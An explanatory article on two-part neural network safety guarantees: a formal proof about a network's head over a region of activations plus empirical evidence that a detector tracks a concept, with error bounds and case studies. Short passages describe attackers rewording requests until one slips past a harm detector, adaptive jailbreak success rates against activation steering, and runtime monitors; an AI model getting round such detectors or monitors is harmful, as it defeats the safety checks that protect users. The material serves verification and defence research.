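# Two-part AI safety guarantees: a proof about activations and evidence that the activations track a concept

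## What a neural network verifier proves, and why safety claims are stated over activations

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A proof needs an exact mathematical description of the set, and many of the sets that matter for safety have none, such as "images in which the road bends right" or "requests for something harmful". Some researchers therefore state and prove the property over the network's activations, which are numbers inside the network. Their guarantee has two parts, a formal proof about a set of activations and an empirical claim that those activations track the intended concept.

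### Layers, activations and the cut

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, adds learned constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each number a layer computes belongs to one neuron, and the vector of all the layer's outputs for a given input is the activation at that layer.

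The first layer of an image network receives pixel brightnesses. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector per token. Each layer adds to these vectors, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most work on language models uses these updated vectors as the activations.

Cutting a neural network at a chosen layer divides it into an encoder, made up of the layers before the cut, and a head, made up of the layers after it. The cut layer's activations are the encoder's output and the head's input. Running the encoder and then the head gives the same output as running the whole network, but a proof about the head alone deals with a smaller network. In a network that turns a camera image into a steering suggestion, the encoder may take in millions of pixels and the head only a few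 hundred numbers.

### What a verifier takes and returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, and decides whether every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the usual definition of a specification, which is this pair of conditions.

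A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one per advisory. An engineer can restrict each input to a range and state a condition that the advisory must meet for every combination of inputs in those ranges.

The specification given to a verifier usually describes a violation, and the verifier searches for an input that fits it. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds at every one of the infinitely many points in the set. A verifier may also run out of time or return "unknown", which leaves open whether the property holds.

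Anyone can confirm a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight of the thirteen tools entered gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winning tool, which did so once. The organisers would eventually like to require verifiers to output a proof with each UNSAT answer.

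Verifiers use two basic methods, exact solving and bound propagation. An exact solver relies on each ReLU having only two modes, "output zero" and "output the input". Once the solver has fixed the mode of every neuron, the whole network is a linear function and linear programming can answer the question. But the number of combinations of modes can double with every neuron. The general problem is NP-hard, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every large instance. Bound propagation avoids trying the combinations. It starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. This is fast and does not produce false proofs, but the ranges are too wide, so it can fail to prove something true.

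A toy network shows how interval arithmetic can fail to prove a true property, and how verifiers usually fix this. The input x lies between −1 and 1, the output is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), and the question is whether the output can fall to −0.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −1 and 2. That range includes −0.5, although the true minimum is 0. The bound is too loose because it combines the smallest value of the first term with the largest value of the second, and no single x produces both. The usual fix is to split the input range, here at zero. For x ≤ 0, the second term is 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1. For x ≥ 0, the first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Both ranges exclude −0.5, which proves that the output can't fall that low.

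Splitting a problem until the bounds are good enough is called branch-and-bound, and the best tools of 2026 combine it with fast bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with UNSAT. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry that computes bounds and never splits, managed 544 UNSAT answers. (It also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.)

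These problems are small by the standards of current AI. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses the same type of architecture as language models, but its networks have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Ladner and Althoff found that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, even though the models they studied were modest. Size alone would be a reason to cut the network and verify only the head. The specification problem is a separate reason, and a faster verifier would not solve it.

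### Why a concept is not a set of limits on pixels or tokens

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, verified a small network that keeps a simulated car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network takes the current and previous measurements of the car's distance from the centre of the road. Engineers can write down the requirement, which is that if both measurements are within 3.25 metres, the network's output plus twice the current measurement minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The network's inputs are the measurements rescaled to unitless numbers between 0 and 1. The rescaling is a known formula (add 4, divide by 8), so software can translate the limits in metres into limits on those inputs.

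A safety requirement is harder to specify when the network's input is a camera image instead of two sensor readings. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that when the road bends strongly to the right, the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left. The output half is simply an inequality on the steering number, but the input half has no counterpart to the 3.25 metres. A given pixel may show asphalt, lane marking, shadow or another car, whether the road bends right or left. The bend appears only in the relation among thousands of pixels, which changes with the weather, the light and the lane the car is in. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that writing the correct specification over inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution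 to the original task. Engineers train a network to read roads because they cannot write the rule for doing so, and a pixel-level specification would need that same rule.

Dropping the input condition does not help. The requirement is false for roads in general, since the car should steer left on a left bend. When Cheng and colleagues let every pixel take any value, verification always produced counterexamples that looked nothing like a road, such as images without texture, and experts rejected them.

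Text is harder to specify because tokens are separate symbols, with no values in between. One meaning can also be worded in an enormous number of ways. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset built around the question "Are you a robot?", with 2,720 queries to which a chatbot should answer that it is not human. A single word can also reverse a meaning, as when "no" is added to "pain when straightening knee", one of the paper's medical examples. A rule that covered every way of asking for something harmful, while excluding similar harmless requests, would already solve the classification problem. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "harmful behavior" as having no natural specification over text.

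The usual substitute for a concept is a small ball around one reference image, meaning every image in which no pixel differs from the reference by more than some radius ε. The verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball. Several image benchmarks in the 2026 competition use radii from 1/255 to 8/255, which is one to eight steps on a 256-step brightness scale. Such a proof is useful against an attacker who adds faint noise to a picture, but it does not cover right bends in general, because the ball around one photograph of a right bend contains slightly noisy versions of that photograph and, in practice, no other road.

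Geng and colleagues measured the distances between genuine examples in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The largest radius in the 2021 competition was 0.05. No two images of the same digit were that close, and the balls that a verifier could certify around the training images covered 0% of the test images. They also found an altered image of a 1, at a distance of 0.2 from the original, that the network classified as an 8. The nearest genuine images of a 1 can be further away than that, so a ball large enough to reach a second genuine example usually also contains an image that the network misclassifies, and the proof fails.

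For text, researchers draw the ball around a sentence's embedding, a vector that represents the sentence. Casadio and colleagues point out that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified ball correspond to any sentence. They also found that smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. Such proofs are mathematically sound, but they may apply to almost no text that a user could type.

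### Moving the property to the activations

Inputs that are far apart as pixels can be close together inside the network. Geng and colleagues listed the neurons that were on, and those that were off, for at least 99% of the training images of the digit 1, and used the list as the specification. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) matched the list, and a verifier proved that the network labels every matching input as a 1. This is a favourable case, because the digit is what the network had learned to report. Still, the proof covers most of the unseen images of a 1, which the same kind of verifier could not cover using balls.

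In general, a concept is represented by a detector, a function of the activations, usually learned, that outputs whether the concept is present. People cannot define a right bend in pixels, but they can label images of roads that bend right, and a small classifier can learn from those labels to recognise the bend in the activations at the cut layer. Cheng and colleagues built such a detector for road images. The verifier then checks whether any activation vector makes the detector output a right bend while the head outputs strong left steering. This check involves two small functions of the same vector and no pixels.

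If the verifier returns UNSAT over all possible activations, the result covers every image, because every image produces some activation at the cut layer. The encoder can be any size, since the proof doesn't depend on its internals. But the set of all vectors is often too large, because it includes activations that no image would produce, and the head may misbehave on those. Researchers therefore restrict the proof to a smaller set, called the region. Sometimes the region also serves as the detector, as when Kezins and colleagues draw it around the activations of known harmful prompts.

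The safety argument then has two parts. The first is the proved property, which a verifier can establish. It says that for every activation that lies in the region and that the detector marks as "bends right", the head does not steer strongly left. This property is only about activation vectors, so the argument also needs the concept link, which is the claim that when a real image shows a right bend, its activation lies in the region and the detector marks it. Labelled examples provide evidence for the concept link. A verifier can't prove it, because that would require a formula for "bends right", and the property is stated over activations because no such formula is available.

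The proof means little without evidence that the detector's reports track real bends. If the detector never reports a right bend, no activation can combine a reported bend with a bad steering suggestion, so the verifier returns UNSAT at once. The proof is correct but gives no assurance about any road.

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. A two-part guarantee supplies two of these narrower claims, one supported by a proof and the other by samples.

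## How the proof and the concept link combine

Consider again the rule that a driving network must never suggest steering strongly left when the road bends right. Write e(x) for the activation that the encoder produces from an image x, and h(z) for the head's output on an activation z. The detector d either accepts z as a right bend (d(z) = 1) or rejects it (d(z) = 0). S is the region, and U is the set of unsafe outputs, here all suggestions to steer strongly left. The two parts of the argument are then:

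- Proved property: for every activation z in S with d(z) = 1, the output h(z) is not in U.
- Concept link: for every image x in which the road bends right, the activation e(x) is in S and d(e(x)) = 1.

If both statements held without exception, the rule would hold too. Any image of a right bend would produce an activation in S that the detector accepts, and the head's output for that activation, which is also the network's output, would be safe.

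*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the step from the head back to the whole network. The properties refer to concepts whose strength software can compute from the activation. Such a property holds for the network on every input in a set B exactly when it holds for the head on every activation the encoder produces from B. Nobody can write down that set of activations for "all road images", so in practice S only approximates it. If S contains the whole set and some extra activations, a proof over S still covers every image, but a counterexample may be an activation that no image produces. If S omits part of the set, a proof over S does not apply to images whose activations are outside S.

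### A bound on unsafe outputs

Real detectors make mistakes and real activations sometimes fall outside S, so the concept link holds only for most inputs. The argument then supports a bound on a probability. Let P(...) stand for the share of images with a given property, among all the images that the car will meet in use. Then:

P(right bend and unsafe output) ≤ P(right bend and detector rejects) + P(activation outside S)

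To see why, take an image that shows a right bend and gets an unsafe output. Its activation cannot be both in S and accepted by the detector, because the proof rules out unsafe outputs for such activations. So the detector rejects the activation, or the activation lies outside S, or both. Adding the probabilities of these two events therefore counts every such image at least once.

The joint miss probability, γ, is the probability that the road bends right and the detector rejects the activation. It equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of images that show a right bend. The probability that an activation falls outside S is δ. If 20% of images show a right bend, the detector misses 1% of those, and 0.1% of all activations fall outside S, then γ is 0.2% and δ is 0.1%. At most 0.3% of images, the sum of the two, can then show a right bend and lead to an unsafe output.

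δ is much easier to measure than γ. Whether an activation lies in S is a calculation, so software can count departures on unlabelled images and can also watch for them while the car is driving. A miss shows up only after somebody has labelled the image as a right bend, and it takes a lot of labelled images to support a very small γ. (Strictly, the bound needs to count only those departures from S that happen on right bends, but counting those takes labels as well.)

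When the region also serves as the detector, γ and δ become one quantity, the probability that an input has the concept and lands outside the region. This probability can be large. Kezins and colleagues drew a single box around the activations of 9,900 harmful prompts in a classifier built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Only 23 of 100 held-out harmful prompts landed in the box, so even a flawless proof over it would not have covered the other 77.

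The bound also gives sensible results for useless detectors. A detector that rejects everything makes the proved property trivially true, but γ then equals the share of images with a right bend, and the bound is no better than having no proof. A detector that accepts everything makes γ zero, but the verifier would then have to show that the head does not steer strongly left on any activation in S, which is false for any network that can drive round a left bend.

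Every miss counts as a failure in this bound, although the head may well steer correctly on most of the images that the detector misses. Multiplying γ by the network's overall rate of bad steering to correct for this would be a mistake, because the detector and the head read the same activation. If the encoder processes a right bend as a left bend, the detector will reject the activation and the head will steer left. The head may therefore steer worst on the images that the detector misses, so any discount to γ would need evidence about how the head behaves on those images.

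A detector that works directly from the image is less exposed to this shared error. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a separate "specification network" that takes the raw pixels as input. In their example, if the specification network recognises a stop sign, the driving network must decelerate. They advise training the specification network on different data from the network under test, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. Since the proof covers every possible image, δ is zero. But the verifier has to analyse both networks in full, starting from the pixels, and in their experiments this meant shrinking photographs of traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and using hidden layers of at most 35 neurons.

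Xie and colleagues tried ten types of traffic sign. For each type, their tool proved that whenever the specification network recognised the sign, the network under test gave the matching answer. They think the sign networks passed because of the low resolution. On handwritten digits, the tool found a counterexample every time it finished. Even for the traffic signs, the proof does not cover signs that the specification network fails to recognise, so γ remains.

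The possibility that the proof is wrong does not belong in the sum. γ and δ are frequencies over many images, but a bug in the verifier, or a difference between the verified head and the one in the car, affects the proof as a whole. An engineer who is 99% sure that the proof is right thinks there is a 1% chance that the true failure rate is higher than the bound, perhaps much higher. Over a million images, a 1% failure rate would produce about 10,000 failures, whereas a 1% chance that the proof is wrong most likely means no extra failures, with a small chance of a great many. More test images improve the estimate of γ but do little to reduce doubt about the proof, for which a second verifier or a machine-checkable proof is more useful.

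### The Audi network

Cheng and colleagues worked out this argument in 2019 for a network that Audi developed as a standby system. The network takes camera images and computes the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow.

The detector is attached to a layer close to the output, which keeps the proof small because only the detector and the last few layers go to the verifier. Those layers use ReLU and batch normalisation (a rescaling that is fixed after training), so exact solvers can handle them.

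The basic version of the argument assumes perfect training and perfect generalization. Perfect training means that the detector classifies every training image correctly. Perfect generalization means that a detector that does so is also correct on every other possible input. Under both assumptions, the detector accepts an image exactly when the road bends right, so γ is zero and a proof about the detector is also a proof about right bends. Engineers can check perfect training directly, but perfect generalization is almost certainly false for any learned classifier of photographs. Taken literally, it also covers images of pure noise, for which it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

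Cheng and colleagues let S be either the whole activation space or a smaller set that provably contains every activation the encoder can produce. In both cases δ is zero. When these sets are too large for the proof to succeed, they choose S to enclose the activations of the training images and add a monitor that raises a warning whenever an activation falls outside S. The proof then applies only when the monitor raises no warning.

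They go on to drop the assumptions of perfect training and perfect generalization, and sort images by what the detector outputs and what the road really does:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | α: the proof applies | β: the proof applies, though the rule does not require it |
| Detector rejects | γ: the rule applies but the proof does not | 1 − α − β − γ: neither applies |

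Only the γ cell is a problem, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proof supports a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. This is the bound above without δ, which they leave to the monitor. They also require the network to give a safe output on every training image of a right bend that the detector rejects, which engineers can check by running the network on those images. The inequality holds without this condition because it already counts every miss as a failure. The check is still useful because steering strongly left on a known image of a right bend would break the rule, and reporting only 1 − γ would hide that violation in the engineers' own data. Passing the check is little evidence about misses among new images.

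With S drawn around the training activations, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network cannot suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend, and they suspect the network itself is the cause. A network that misjudges a bend seems more likely to steer too little than to swerve the wrong way, so the proof probably covers the less likely fault. The images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues gave no value for γ, and a value measured on those images would have applied only to that segment.

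The method failed for some other concepts, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, where the trained detector did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the network's purpose. A network that reduces millions of pixels to a few numbers discards whatever those numbers do not depend on, so the layers near the output may no longer contain information about the cars alongside. A detector this unreliable misses about half of the relevant images, and no proof about the head can make up for that. Cutting the network earlier might preserve the information, but the verifier would then have to analyze a larger head. For these concepts, they suggest looking for counterexamples instead, by collecting more data or deliberately altering images.

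### When the concept is rare

Because γ is a share of all inputs, 1 − γ can be high even when the detector is poor. If the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs and γ is 0.05%, the guarantee is 99.95%, but the detector misses half of the inputs that have the concept. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 have the concept, and the proof can apply to only 500 of them. A detector that rejects every input would still have a guarantee of 99.9%.

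| Share of inputs with the concept | Joint miss probability γ | Guarantee 1 − γ | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 99.95% | 50% |
| 0.1%, detector rejects everything | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |

δ has the same weakness. If 0.1% of all activations fall outside S and the concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, the figures leave open that every relevant input falls outside S.

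The right figure depends on the claim. To estimate how many dangerous suggestions a fleet of cars will produce, one can use γ + δ, which bounds their number per image. The claim "when the road bends right, the network does not steer strongly left" concerns only right bends, so the bound has to be divided by the share of images that show one. In the earlier example, 0.3% divided by 20% gives 1.5%, so up to 15 right bends in 1,000 could get an unsafe output. For a chatbot, the share of harmful requests depends on who is using it, and an attacker may send only harmful requests. A guarantee that looks strong because harmful requests are rare among ordinary users gives little protection against an attacker.

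A network's accuracy can vary greatly with the situation. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. Using 11,108 images, they estimated that the network was correct 96% of the time when the aircraft was within 2.7 metres of the line. When the aircraft was further out, the network was correct only 60% of the time on one side and 32% on the other, and otherwise placed it near the line. In normal taxiing the aircraft is presumably near the line most of the time, so average accuracy would be much higher than accuracy in the positions where the controller most needs a correct estimate.

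### Which detector errors are dangerous

The concept is the condition in the steering rule, which requires a safe output if the road bends right. Misses are the dangerous error because the proof does not apply to images that the detector rejects. False alarms are harmless for safety, but they extend the proof to images that the rule does not cover, such as some straight roads, and this can make the proof fail. For instance, if the detector accepts a few left bends, the head's correct left steering on them will appear as a counterexample. An engineer can therefore lower the detector's threshold to reduce misses, but this makes the proof harder.

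The concept can also be the conclusion. Mangal and colleagues checked an image classifier for properties such as "if the network outputs 'truck', then wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears", to find out whether the network calls something a truck for the right reasons. They measured concepts with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They used a learned linear map to convert the classifier's activation into CLIP's activation space, then compared it with captions that mention wheels or ears.

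For this property the dangerous error is a false alarm. Suppose the classifier outputs "truck" for a picture of a dog, and the detector wrongly finds more wheel than ear. The proved property holds for that image, but the claim about the image is false. The same reasoning as before gives the bound:

P(output "truck" and wheels not stronger than ears) ≤ P(wheels not stronger than ears, but detector finds that they are) + P(activation outside S)

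A miss doesn't cause the same harm. If the detector overlooks the wheels on a real truck, the verifier will find a false counterexample, and the proof will fail when it might have succeeded.

In general, the detector's version of the condition must be true whenever the real condition is, and the real conclusion must be true whenever the detector's version of it is. Errors in the opposite directions can only make the property harder to prove.

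When a property's condition requires a concept to be absent, the dangerous detector error is a false alarm rather than a miss. Mangal and colleagues also discuss the property that an image with metal and wheels but without ears must be classified as a truck or a car. If the detector misses the metal or the wheels, or wrongly finds ears on a truck, the image no longer meets the condition and the proof does not apply to it. The argument therefore has to include the error rate that matters for the property, not just a single accuracy figure for the detector.

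Restating a property in a logically equivalent form does not change which error is dangerous. For example, "if a request is harmful, the model refuses" is equivalent to "if the model complies, the request is harmless". If a harm detector misses a harmful request, the matching harmlessness detector wrongly accepts it.

### "For all" in the proof and "usually" in the link

The proved property holds for every activation in S, including activations that no image will ever produce. Without perfect generalization, the concept link holds only for some share of the inputs from a particular source, so the combined guarantee is also about a share of those inputs. Unless γ and δ are exactly zero, it does not imply that the network never steers strongly left on a right bend.

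If cars that Audi had tested on a motorway moved to mountain roads, the proof would still hold because the head would be the same. But γ and δ might be quite different, and somebody would have to measure them again.

Attackers make the mismatch worse. A frequency estimated from ordinary use applies only when nobody is choosing inputs to defeat the detector. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can try different wordings until one gets past the detector, then reuse it and share it. The proof protects against attackers only for activations that lie in S and that the detector accepts.

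The chance of a miss also grows with the number of images. If each image independently has a 0.05% chance of being a miss, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 images is about 39%. But consecutive camera images show the same bend from slightly different positions, so misses would tend to come in runs rather than independently. That may be worse, because a car can probably recover more easily from one bad suggestion than from two seconds of them.

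Păsăreanu and colleagues encountered this accumulation in their aircraft study. They left the perception network unverified and computed which sequences of position estimates would keep the aircraft on the taxiway and within a safe turning angle. They showed that the controller is safe as long as the network's estimates form one of those sequences. They then used the error frequencies from the 11,108 images to calculate the probability that the network breaks this assumption at some point. The probability tended towards 1 as the number of steps grew, although it rose much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. In their design, a monitor stops the system when the assumption is broken, so the accumulated errors lead to interruptions and the aircraft stays safe.

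When a concept is the condition of a property, the proof doesn't cover inputs where the detector misses the concept, and the verifier still returns UNSAT. When the concept is the conclusion, an exception to the concept link appears as a counterexample. Mangal and colleagues attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of the relevant training images. But if the detector finds that "wheels stronger than ears" fails on even one correctly classified truck, the property must also fail over a box that contains the activations of all correctly classified trucks. They found that properties held only in small regions, and a few of the boxes where all the properties held contained just one valid input. They often traced the violations to noise in the region, meaning activations unlike those of real images.

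### An older version in requirements engineering

Software engineers made a similar division long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Requirements engineering means establishing what a system must achieve in the world before anyone builds it. *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gave the field a framework. Zave says the paper explains the "precise nature of requirements, specifications, and domain knowledge" and the relationships among them.

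*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. The requirement concerns the building, where the lift must come to a floor when somebody presses the button for it. The specification concerns only what the control computer can sense and switch. For example, the computer must turn the motor off when a sensor at the floor comes on. Facts about the environment connect the two. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The requirement must follow from the specification and the stated facts about the environment alone, so any other fact the deduction needs must be stated too.

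In a two-part guarantee, the proved property takes the place of the specification, and the concept link takes the place of the environment facts. Jackson demands a complete list, so the argument must also include the assumption that the activation lies in S. Without it, the proved property and the claim "the detector recognises right bends" do not entail the steering rule. Jackson explains that the environment side is hard to make exact because almost any general statement about the physical world may have exceptions, whereas engineers build computers so that a formal description of them is reliable.

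van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives an example from aviation. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a rainy day, the serious incident that followed might have resulted from a wrong assumption behind the braking logic, namely that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. On a wet runway a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. The engineers' derivation could have been entirely correct and the braking logic still wrong, just as a proof about the head can be correct while the detector misses a bend.

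The lift argument assumes its environment facts are true, but a learned detector is known to be wrong some of the time. Van Lamsweerde observes that such arguments become much more complicated when something must hold in at least a given percentage of cases, and that engineers had little support for handling them. The argument for the bound γ + δ is about the simplest of that type.

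## The proved part: choosing a region of activations and checking it

The bound γ + δ assumes a proof that the head never gives an unsafe output on any activation in S that the detector accepts. To get this proof, engineers choose a cut layer and S, write the detector and the head as constraints, and use a verifier to search for a violation. The choice of S affects both how hard the proof is and how many inputs it covers.

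### From a cut network to a query

A head small enough to check by hand shows the steps. Suppose the cut layer has two neurons, with activations z₁ and z₂. The head computes the steering value z₁ − 2z₂, where negative values mean left and anything at or below −1 is unsafe. The detector accepts an activation as a right bend if z₁ − z₂ is at least 1. The verifier looks for an activation that meets both of these constraints:

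- z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1 (the detector accepts)
- z₁ − 2z₂ ≤ −1 (the steering is unsafe)

If S contains all activations, the answer is SAT. One counterexample is z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 3, which gives a steering value of −2.

Now suppose z₂ never exceeded 1.5 on the training images, and the engineer adds the constraint z₂ ≤ 1.5 to define S. The detector's constraint makes z₁ at least z₂ + 1, so the steering value is at least 1 − z₂, which is at least −0.5. The answer is UNSAT. If a new image produces z₂ = 3, the proof does not apply to it.

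In a real network, the verifier receives a constraint for every weighted sum in the head and splits on the ReLUs when necessary. A linear detector adds one more constraint, and a neural detector adds constraints for its own layers.

After a SAT answer, the engineer still does not know whether any image produces that activation. To find out, they would have to search for an image that the encoder maps to (4, 3), and that search involves the whole network, which the cut was meant to avoid. So engineers tend to shrink S and try again. Each smaller S makes the proof easier but may exclude activations that real images produce.

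### Ways to get a region

Taking all activations as S requires no assumption and makes δ zero, but the proof often fails, as it did in the example.

Running bound propagation through the encoder gives a smaller region and still requires no assumption about the data. For images, the method lets every pixel take any value from black to white and computes a range for each neuron at the cut layer that contains the neuron's value for every possible image. These ranges become very wide because the looseness of interval arithmetic compounds with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate ranges, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 in one with six such layers.

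For text, the starting set is every possible token sequence. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

A verifier that can see the model's internals can avoid this problem. Many language models contain layer normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales each activation vector so that its entries average zero and their squares average one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that no entry of a normalised vector with d entries can then exceed √(d − 1) in size. This limit holds for every text of any length, so it defines a region with δ equal to zero.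 For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the limit is about 28, while a typical entry has a size of about 1, so the head would have to behave well on many activations that probably no text produces.

Most engineers therefore record the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training examples and take the resulting box as S. They assume that new inputs will stay inside it, and δ measures how often they don't.

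Such a box can exclude many new inputs, even ones from the same source as the training examples. With n training examples, the chance that a new input from that source falls above or below all the training values on a given neuron is 2/(n + 1), which is only 0.02% for 10,000 examples. But the cut layer may have 4,000 neurons, and an input is outside the box if it is out of range on any one of them, so the chance of falling outside can be as high as 80%. It is lower when the neurons vary together. This may partly explain why most of the held-out harmful prompts fell outside the box that Kezins and colleagues drew. Widening the box by a margin includes more inputs but makes the proof harder.

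### Neuron patterns

A region need not limit every neuron. The on/off lists that Geng and colleagues introduced in 2022, known as neuron patterns, leave most of that choice to a threshold, which was 99% in the proof for the digit 1. Lowering it lets more neurons into the list, so fewer inputs match. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the counts over all ten digits were:

| A neuron joins the list if it is on (or off) for | Images that match their own digit's list | Matches with another digit's list |
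|---|---|---|
| all training images of the digit | 9,749 | 208 |
| at least 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| at least 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| at least 90% | 778 | 0 |

The first row has the best coverage but is the hardest to prove anything about. Its list for the digit 1 matches 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, but it also matches eight images of other digits. A proof that the network labels every match as a 1 could succeed only if the network labeled all eight as a 1. Geng and colleagues' proof for the digit 1 instead uses the 99% list. The assumption is then that an image of the digit matches the list, and in that row about 22% of the test images do not.

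*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) automates the search for patterns. It trains a decision tree to predict the network's behaviour from the activations at a chosen layer. Each path through the tree that leads to a single outcome becomes a rule, a list of conditions on neurons. In an MNIST example, a rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training images. On test images, it had 100% precision and covered 78% of the images it was meant for. A rule for the digit 2 covered 917 training images. On test images, it had 95% precision and covered 18% of the images it was meant for. Both rules were right about every training image they covered, so being right on the training data did not guarantee that a rule held in general.

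The tool then tries to prove the rule with the most training examples behind it. It draws one box around the training inputs that satisfy the rule and another around their activations, and passes both to the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool fixes the activation to that of one training image and tries again. If this fails too, it fixes the input as well. This last attempt always returns UNSAT, because the network is already known to handle that image correctly. The procedure therefore always ends, but the "proved" rule may cover only one image, so a user needs to know which attempt succeeded. Even a proof from the first attempt holds only inside the boxes, and a new input can satisfy the rule but lie outside them.

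### Forcing activations into the region

A system can also push activations into S while it runs. Tran, Verma and colleagues do this for language models in *Barrier Steering* (2026), using control barrier functions, a tool from control engineering. A barrier b is a function of a system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. If a controller limits how fast b can fall as it approaches zero, a state that starts safe stays safe. An engineer can write the formula for b by hand for a robot that must keep away from a wall, but Tran and colleagues train a small network to compute b from layer 20 activations recorded on safe and unsafe responses. Only whole responses have labels, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe.

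For each new token, the system evaluates b on the activation and leaves it alone if b is zero or positive. If b is negative, the system considers the step u from the previous token's activation to this one, and replaces it with the nearest step that satisfies

∇b · u + α b ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the slope of b, and α sets the steering strength. If b is −5 and α is 0.01, the new step must raise b by at least 0.05, as estimated from the slope.

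Tran and colleagues prove that, under a local approximation, this condition keeps a state in the learned safe set if it is already there, and shrinks a violation in each step to at most e^(−α) of its size. The main experiments use α = 0.01, so the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per step. The approximation also limits the guarantee, because the system takes the slope at the current activation but starts the step from the previous one. They state that the method gives no worst-case guarantee and that the steered activation may still lie outside the safe set. They add that later layers can produce unsafe text from an activation that b rates as safe.

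The measured effect is far larger than the theorem implies. On Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate of nine standard attacks fell from 19.5% to 0%, but an attack that adapts to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time, down from 70%. On Llama2-7B, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 72% to 1.6%. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to about 1%, but increased the model's refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 29% to 70%. The case for this method is therefore empirical, and the theorem adds little to it.

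A stricter design could make δ zero by recomputing b after steering and ending the response if b was still negative. Every activation that reached the later layers would then lie in the learned safe set. This would cut some responses short, much as the monitor in the aircraft study stops the system. Experiments would still have to test whether the learned set contains only harmless activations.

### Where to cut

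The position of the cut determines which of the network's errors a verifier can find. For example, the fifth layer of a ten-layer driving network might mistake a bridge's shadow for a left bend on a road that bends right. If the cut comes after layer 3, the detector may still recognise the right bend, and layer 5 is part of the head, so the verifier can find the error as a counterexample. If the cut comes after layer 8, the detector and the head both receive activations that already contain the error. The detector then reports no right bend, so the proof does not apply, and engineers can find the miss only with labelled images.

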